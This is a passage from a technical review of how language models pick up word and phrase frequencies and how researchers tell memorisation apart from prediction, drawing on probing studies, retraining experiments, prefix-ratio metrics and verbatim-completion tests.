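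The steps are also not evidence of memorisation, because they occurred on validation text, where storing the training sequences would help only if the same passages appeared there too.

### Reading frequencies from inside a model

A model that uses word frequencies must store them somewhere. The simplest place would be output biases, but GPT-2 has none. Its last layer multiplies a vector by a matrix to give each token a score, so one fixed direction in that vector could serve the same purpose. The blog post *GPT2 is unigram-ist* looks for such a direction by fitting a single vector that the matrix turns into the unigram distribution.

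The search succeeded almost as soon as training began. With random weights, the best distribution for a medium-sized GPT-2 had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 7.78 from the true frequencies. After 100 training steps it was 0.21, and after 400,000 it was 0.08. A small GPT-2 gave similar results. The vector has hundreds of adjustable numbers, but the poor fit with random weights shows that they can't produce a match by themselves. The fit was worst for the rarest tokens, whose frequencies the best distribution consistently overestimated.

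The post shows that frequencies can be read from the output matrix, but not that the model ever produces the fitted vector when it processes text.

#### Separating frequency from association

Finding bigram probabilities inside a model is harder, because a bigram probability already contains the frequency of the second word. Suppose "for" makes up 1 per cent of all tokens but half of the tokens after "thanks". Its log-probability after "thanks" splits into two parts:

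ln 0.5 = ln 0.01 + ln (0.5/0.01), or −0.69 = −4.61 + 3.91.

The probability of "for" after "thanks" can be split into the overall frequency of "for" and the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely "for" becomes after "thanks". If someone can read bigram probabilities from a model's activations, the model may hold only the overall word frequencies. Trigram probabilities split similarly into a bigram probability and the extra association with the token two places back.

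Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tested the parts separately. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. The R² here describes something different from the R² in Michaelov and colleagues' study. There, text statistics predicted the model's outputs. Here, the model's activations predict text statistics, and R² is the share of variance in those statistics that the probe recovers for n-grams left out of its training. The table gives the result for the best layer at the end of training:

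| Quantity to read from the activations | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram log-probability | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Bigram log-probability | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| Bigram association only | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| Trigram log-probability | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| Trigram association only | 0.157 | 0.179 |

Probes recovered three quarters of the variance in trigram probabilities, but less than a fifth once the bigram part was removed. The first result is therefore weak evidence of a trigram table. The probes recovered the bigram association much better, so the models do represent more than single-word frequencies.

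The trigram result doesn't prove that the models lack the information. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues calculated the statistics from a fairly small collection of Wikipedia articles, without smoothing, and included triples that occurred only twice among their samples. Association scores for such rare triples contain much chance variation, which no probe could recover. A linear probe would also miss information stored in a more complicated form.

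The probes read a model's activations after it had processed the token, so they test what the model records about a token it has already read. This may differ from what it uses to predict the next one. Training checkpoints support this distinction. The two models' predictions were closest to the unigram table at steps 256 and 128 of 143,000 and then moved away from it, but word frequencies remained easy to read from the activations throughout.

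#### Where the loss is sensitive

In the same study, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues also tested whether training was acting on these directions. A probe for word frequency picks out one direction in the space of activations. They calculated what share of the loss gradient lay along that direction, compared it with the share expected for a random direction, and subtracted the result for a probe trained on random targets. A high value means small changes along the frequency direction would affect the loss unusually strongly.

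In both models, sensitivity to unigram, bigram and trigram probabilities had its first clear peak before the model's predictions came closest to the corresponding n-gram table. In at least one layer of the larger model, sensitivity to unigram frequency fell after the early peak, rose again and was still high at the end of training.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues also compared sensitivity with probe performance for 12 properties, including parts of speech and types of names. In the larger model, sensitivity first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for nine of the 12. The order was less clear when they instead used the point at which half of the total sensitivity had accumulated, which came before the steepest improvement for only four.

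They warn that their measure doesn't show whether a model relies on a property. A gradient describes the effect of a small change in the activations. Testing for reliance would involve removing the frequency direction and checking which predictions get worse.

### Neurons and circuits that use frequencies

Some researchers have changed the network itself. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies individual neurons that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, pₖ. Adding c ln pₖ to the score of token k multiplies its probability by pₖᶜ, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If one word is 1,000 times as common as another, c = 0.1 roughly doubles the odds in favour of the common word. The output moves towards the unigram distribution when c is positive and away from it when c is negative.

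The researchers held a neuron's activity at its average value and measured how the predictions changed. This intervention gives better evidence of what the model uses than a probe does. It shows that some neurons adjust how much the model relies on frequency, but not that the model's other predictions start from a frequency table.

Evidence about phrases is more mixed. Michaelov and colleagues cite work by Voita and others, who found neurons in the OPT models that seem to respond only to a few specific n-grams. Larger models had more of these neurons. A neuron that activates after one particular phrase looks like an entry in an n-gram table, but its activity alone doesn't show which next token it makes more likely, or whether the prediction would change without it.

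In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models for circuits, small sets of weights that make bigram predictions when the rest are switched off. The circuits they found contained less than 0.2 per cent of the weights, mostly in the first feed-forward layer. A search like this could succeed even if the full model worked differently, because a large network contains a vast number of possible subsets. Removing the circuits is a more informative test, and the models performed much worse without them.

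The damage shows that the models rely on these weights, but it's not specific to bigrams. Every later layer builds on the first layer's output, so removing important weights from the first layer would probably also harm predictions that depend on long contexts. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the bigram circuits persist throughout training but seem to become less effective and less distinct in its later stages.

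A model that behaves like a bigram table may not store a separate entry for each pair of words. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained transformers on an artificial language in which broad categories of tokens follow each other in a fixed order, while narrower categories determine which tokens can go together. In the model whose token vectors they tracked, the broad categories had separated by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. A language model could learn that nouns follow articles before it learns which nouns follow "the", and its predictions would correlate with a bigram table's at both stages.

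## Tests that separate memorisation from prediction in natural text

On uniform data, the sampling distribution serves as the reference model. Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so researchers testing whether a model has memorised a passage have to estimate how well it would have predicted that passage without training on it. The tests differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

### Comparing average losses

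An n-gram floor is the easiest estimate to compute. If a model's loss on its training text is below the bigram floor, the model must be using more than pairs of tokens, but it may be using longer patterns rather than stored passages. Floors for much longer runs can't distinguish between the two, because a table of long runs stores the training set. A loss above the floor doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model can reproduce a few passages exactly and predict the rest badly.

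Held-out text, which the model hasn't trained on, is a better standard because it allows for general patterns of any length. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 112 million weights on web pages, news stories and Wikipedia articles. The models correctly predicted 44, 48 and 66 per cent of the tokens in their training texts, but only 28, 31 and 50 per cent in new texts from the same collections.

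A gap like this is evidence of memorisation only if the two sets of text are equally predictable. Held-out text from a later year may be harder to predict because its subjects are new. But if the held-out set contains near-copies of training passages, memorisation improves predictions on both sets and doesn't show up in the gap.

The gap can also exceed the amount memorised, because memorising some texts can make a model worse at predicting others. In the earlier example of uniform data with 1,000 tokens, a model that stores 44 per cent of the labels lowers its training loss from 6.91 to 3.89 nats per token. If it makes confident wrong predictions on new sequences and its loss there is 7.9, the gap is 4.0, although memorising lowered the training loss by only 3.0. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data, and accuracy on new text began to fall after about five, so this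 effect probably accounts for part of their gaps.

An average gap doesn't identify the memorised passages. Membership inference tries to find them by guessing that any passage with a loss below some cutoff was in the training data. Morris and colleagues tried the method on models trained on web text and measured success by the F1 score, where 0.5 meant random guessing in their set-up. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.55 when the dataset became nine times as large. They predict that the method fails on an average passage if a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, as they say modern models have. Such a model could still have memorised particular passages, since a few exceptions hardly affect the average. In some of their smaller experiments, the score was 0.97 even though the model couldn't reproduce any passage exactly, so a recall test would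 have missed this memorisation too.

### Subtracting what a reference model predicts

Subtraction gives a figure for each passage. Suppose a 50-token passage from a medical report has a loss of 3.1 nats per token under a reference model and 0.4 under the trained model. An ideal compression program would need 155 nats to encode the passage with the reference model's probabilities, and 20 nats with the trained model's. The apparent memorisation is

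50 × (3.1 − 0.4) = 135 nats, or 135/ln 2 ≈ 195 bits.

The passage is more than 10⁵⁸ times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. This rules out chance, but the trained model might be better at predicting medical reports in general. Suppose it was trained on thousands of other medical reports, while the reference is a general language model. On reports that were in neither model's training data, the trained model might have a loss of 1.6 nats per token and the reference 3.1. Subtracting one loss from the other would then give 75 nats (108 bits) of "memorisation" for a 50-token passage that the trained model was never trained on.

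The table shows how the figure for the original passage depends on the reference:

| Reference | Loss per token | Apparent memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess over 50,000 tokens | 10.82 nats | 752 bits |
| General language model | 3.1 nats | 195 bits |
| Model trained on other medical reports | 1.6 nats | 87 bits |
| Model that has also memorised the passage | 0.3 nats | 0 bits |

*TRAP* (2026) describes this problem for models that are trained further on a specialised dataset. A general reference accounts for grammar, common phrases and general knowledge, but not for what the model has legitimately learned from the new data. One way to detect the problem is to run the same subtraction on unseen passages from the same source. If they also appear memorised, the reference is too weak.

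A reference can also be too strong, as in the last row of the table. Even if it has never seen the passage, it can hide memorisation by predicting much better than the model being tested. If memorising a passage lowers a small model's loss from 4.0 to 3.3 nats per token, a large reference with a loss of 3.1 still does better, so the estimate of memorisation is zero.

### Web text before and after a model fills up

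Morris and colleagues applied subtraction to models of various sizes, trained on different amounts of web text. They cut the text into sequences of 64 tokens and removed all duplicates, including the 1 to 2 per cent of sequences that became identical only after cutting. One reference model had the same number of weights as the model under test but had trained on the entire dataset. The other, which they call an oracle, was whichever model had the lowest loss on the evaluation text, and could be much larger.

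Total memorisation across the training sequences rose with the size of the dataset until the dataset held more information than the model could store, and then it fell. On uniformly random data, the total had levelled off instead.

The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. The turning point came at roughly 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room to store sequences separately has to share information between them, which leads it to learn general patterns.

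The explanation is plausible, but two features of the method could exaggerate the decline in memorisation. As in the experiments on random data, the models may have trained on each sequence in the largest datasets too few times to memorise it fully. The oracle also becomes harder to beat as the datasets grow. On larger datasets the small models predicted worse than the oracle on average, and wherever that happens the method estimates zero memorisation, even if the small model has stored something.

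Morris and colleagues also tested whether the models could continue a sequence exactly after reading its first 32 tokens. With very small training sets, the models could do this for every training sequence. As the training set grew, the success rate fell towards the rate for 10,000 sequences that the models had never seen, which was above zero. Morris and colleagues conclude that, for large training sets without duplicates, generalisation explains all the exact continuations.

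Equal rates support this conclusion for the training set as a whole, but can't exclude a few memorised sequences. In another experiment by Morris and colleagues, a model trained past its capacity could reproduce one Japanese sequence from a single token. The agreement between the rates also depends on removing duplicates, which are common in ordinary training data. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other datasets, architectures or training methods.

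### Retraining without the passage

The best-matched reference is the same kind of model, trained in the same way on the same data except for the passage in question. Zhang and colleagues define counterfactual memorisation as the difference that the passage makes:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x.

Two training runs also differ by chance, so one retraining run isn't enough, and retraining separately for every document would take far too much computing. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 models on each of their three collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the rest, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to score every document. The document rankings became fairly stable with 100 to 200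 models.

Models that had trained on a 1937 news report, printed entirely in capitals, predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that hadn't, which gave the report a score of 0.65. An ordinary news story about a suspended student scored 0.28, and two notices about stock options, generated from the same template, scored 0.04. In the news collection, 85 per cent of documents never scored above 0.2 during training.

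The score is misleading as a test of whether a model has stored a widely copied text, because the model may still be able to recite a document with a low score. About 38,000 of the news documents had at least one near-copy in the collection, and among these, documents with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). If a document has ten near-copies, a model trained without it has only a 6 per cent chance of missing all ten (0.75¹⁰). Most such models can learn the text from a copy, so including the original makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues intended the score to work this way, because they wanted to set aside common knowledge and find rare information.

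The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models that had trained on them couldn't learn them well. Accuracy records only whether the correct token was the model's first choice. If training on a document raises a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.99, the accuracy stays the same, although subtracting the losses would give a difference of 0.5 nats. The experiments used small models, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that in larger ones, memorising a document could affect predictions on others that share its meaning but not its wording.

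Researchers can avoid most of the retraining by planning the comparison before they train a model. For *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation, researchers inserted some test passages into the training data 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and left others out. They can then compare seen and unseen passages using a single model. Because each number of insertions uses different passages, the comparison is reliable only for averages over many passages.

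### Allowing for what the model would have learned anyway

Counterfactual memorisation can be measured at each epoch, by comparing models trained with and without a string at the same point in training. But the model without the string might learn to predict it equally well a little later. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, therefore propose a stricter measure, contextual memorisation. Its threshold is the lowest loss that the string reaches at any epoch of a training run that excludes it. Below that threshold, the score is

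(lowest loss without the string − current loss with the string) / lowest loss without the string.

Here is an invented example:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when training without the string | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Loss when training with the string | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Memorisation begins at epoch 2 by the counterfactual measure, when the two losses separate, and at epoch 4 by the contextual measure, when the lower loss first drops below 1.0. At epoch 5 the counterfactual score is (1.3 − 0.3)/1.3 = 0.77 and the contextual score is (1.0 − 0.3)/1.0 = 0.70. The contextual measure uses the lowest baseline loss over all epochs, which can't exceed the baseline loss at any one epoch. Contextual memorisation therefore never starts earlier or scores higher than counterfactual memorisation. The contextual measure is also unaffected by the late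 rise in baseline loss from 1.0 to 1.3, which comes from overfitting to other strings and would inflate a simple difference between the two losses.

Ghosh and colleagues compared both measures with a fixed threshold, which counts a string as memorised once its loss falls below 0.2. In the example, that hasn't happened by epoch 5. They used strings of digits or letters generated by formal grammars, or explicit sets of rules. In some grammars, each rule had one alternative with a 95 per cent probability and another with 5 per cent, so some strings were far more frequent than others. The main results come from Mistral-7B, a pretrained model that they trained further for 50 epochs on up to 1,024 strings. They also tested 17 other models.

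The loss on three strings fell below the fixed threshold at epochs 6, 10 and 12, in order from the most to the least frequent. By the counterfactual and contextual measures, the model memorised them in the opposite order, though not in every language. A frequent string is built from rules that many other strings share, so a model can learn to predict it well without seeing it. Under these two measures, its loss therefore has to fall further before it counts as memorised.

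The measures also disagreed about whole datasets. At the epoch when the model was best at predicting new strings, the fixed threshold gave these results:

- In a language with fairly even string frequencies, it counted no strings as memorised, whereas the other measures counted nearly all of them.
- In a language with very uneven frequencies, it counted nearly all strings as memorised, whereas the other measures counted only some of them.

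Adding training strings increased memorisation as measured by the fixed threshold but reduced it by the other two measures. In the uneven language, a model can reach a low loss largely by learning which rules are common, and a fixed threshold counts this as memorisation.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn a language as well as possible without memorising some training strings. They use a lenient test, counting a string as memorised if its loss is below the threshold by any amount, though the average score was also above zero. The evidence comes mostly from small datasets that the models were trained on for many passes, so it doesn't prove that memorisation is unavoidable in general.

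Measuring contextual memorisation also takes a lot of computation, since each string needs another training run. In most of the experiments, Ghosh and colleagues replaced that run with the lowest loss on an unseen string of similar frequency. The replacement works only if equally frequent strings are equally easy to learn, which they acknowledge may not be true. They found that the measures give different starting points for memorisation in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text too, but say the results need wider testing on natural language.

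### Changing the prefix

Another group of tests needs no retraining. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", it may have memorised a sentence, or it may produce that name because it is a common placeholder. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, separate these cases by replacing the prefix. They calculate

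probability of the suffix after its own prefix / average probability of the suffix after random prefixes,

using 5,000 random prefixes from the training data for the average. A sequence counts as memorised if the suffix is likely enough after its own prefix and the ratio is above a threshold.

In the largest OPT and Llama models, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for four-token names of people, places and organisations. Among sequences that occur only once in the training data, it was still about 40 per cent. As a check, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small GPT-2 without each of 50 Wikipedia passages. The logarithm of the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which supports using the ratio to rank sequences but not to measure how much a model has stored.

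The ratio is high for any suffix that depends on its prefix, whether the model has memorised the link or follows a general rule, and this check doesn't address that weakness. For example, a prefix that counts from 1 to 20 makes "21, 22, 23" far more likely than a random prefix does, even if the model has never seen that list. Conversely, if a model has seen a text so often that it produces it after many different prefixes, the ratio falls and the text can be mistaken for merely common text. The results also depend on the threshold, which Tiwari and colleagues set separately for each model, using the average ratio for sequences known to be easy to predict. They warn that a poor choice would flag too many sequences or too few.

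Researchers can also change the prefix to find memorised text that an ordinary recall test misses. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a longer prefix can bring out a memorised passage that a shorter one does not, but it can't make a model produce whatever suffix the tester chooses. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) describes a test that keeps the prefix unchanged and places related or irrelevant documents before it.

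In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) used edited prompts to test methods meant to make a model forget a passage. After one such method, a small model given the original prompts still reproduced 19 tokens of the passage on average. They then tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt and recorded the longest match. Moving the start or end of the prompt raised the average to 35 tokens, and replacing words with similar ones raised it to 31. Some of the increase was inevitable, because they kept the best of many attempts and some prompts included extra tokens from the passage. Still, a model's failure to reproduce a text from one prompt is weak evidence that it has forgotten the text.

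### Completing text after its removal

A long exact match isn't decisive evidence of memorisation either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. For every training document, they checked whether a model given the first 25 tokens could produce the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights succeeded on 151,598 of these 50-token sequences. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text. The new model could still complete about 40 per cent of them.

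Many of these sequences had survived in the training data in a slightly different form. Liu and colleagues searched for a random selection of them and found near-copies of every one. One sequence was the best-known sentence of the US Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men". When they deleted every stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the completion rate fell to about 1 per cent. A larger share of the remaining successes were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively composed an unseen passage word for word, though they tested only models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

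In many of the cases behind the 40 per cent figure, the second model had probably memorised the text from near-copies, so the figure doesn't mean that models can often guess ordinary prose exactly. Exact recall of a text can't show which document a model learned it from. A model retrained without one version of a text can still learn it from another, which can make the text look unmemorised.

Checking for shared n-grams doesn't reliably show that a text is new to a model. Liu and colleagues also trained existing models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of a recent text about 250 tokens long. Random tokens replaced about half of the original ones, and no copy contained a long run from the original. Even a model with half a billion weights still learned to complete the original word for word. These copies were artificial, but the same check can miss near-copies in real data. A held-out set chosen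 for its lack of long matches may therefore still contain text that the model has effectively seen.

### Tokens that a model recites without storing

Even when a model has memorised a passage, it may not have stored every token in it. Huang and colleagues continued training Pythia models in pairs that started from the same checkpoint. They repeatedly inserted new passages into the training data of one model in each pair, but not into that of the other, the control. They examined 2,000 tokens from 120 passages that a model with 160 million weights had learned to recite. The control correctly predicted about a quarter of these tokens without having been trained on the passages.

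Huang and colleagues also tested which recited tokens depend on the prefix that triggers the recitation. Each layer of the model produces a vector for each token in the prefix. The researchers replaced these vectors one at a time with vectors from unrelated text and checked whether the next recited token changed. In the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the word "thank" depended on the prefix, but the "you" after it did not. Once "thank" is in the text, a model needs only phrase statistics to predict "you". The share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the recitation went on. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model stores information about some of the tokens and predicts the rest as it would in any other text.

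The test could miss some dependencies. If two vectors carry the same stored information, replacing either one alone changes nothing, so the token appears not to depend on the trigger. The main analysis also used only 50 passages in the smallest model, though the same pattern appeared in a model with 6.9 billion weights.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues copied internal vectors from the model that had memorised the passages into the control. The control could then produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. Transfers that produced the next token usually still worked when the control used its own weights for that layer's attention or feed-forward step. Much of the computation involved in reciting a passage therefore already exists in a model that hasn't memorised it.

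Pretraining may reduce the amount that a model has to store, which would explain why better language models memorise more. After the same number of repetitions, later checkpoints could recite longer stretches than earlier ones. All but one checkpoint also recited longer stretches of natural passages than of the same tokens in random order. Both results would be expected if this explanation is right.

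A model that is good at general prediction can also seem to have memorised a text after seeing it once. Huang and colleagues examined the rarest sequences that the 6.9-billion-weight model could recite. Just over half were filled-in templates, and the rest were variants of other texts, regular patterns such as number sequences, or combinations of common phrases. Either the training data contained more versions than an exact search had found, or the model could already produce the sequence before it appeared in training. When they inserted new passages into the training data once, in a batch of 128 sequences, the same model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row from natural text and about 5 from shuffled text.
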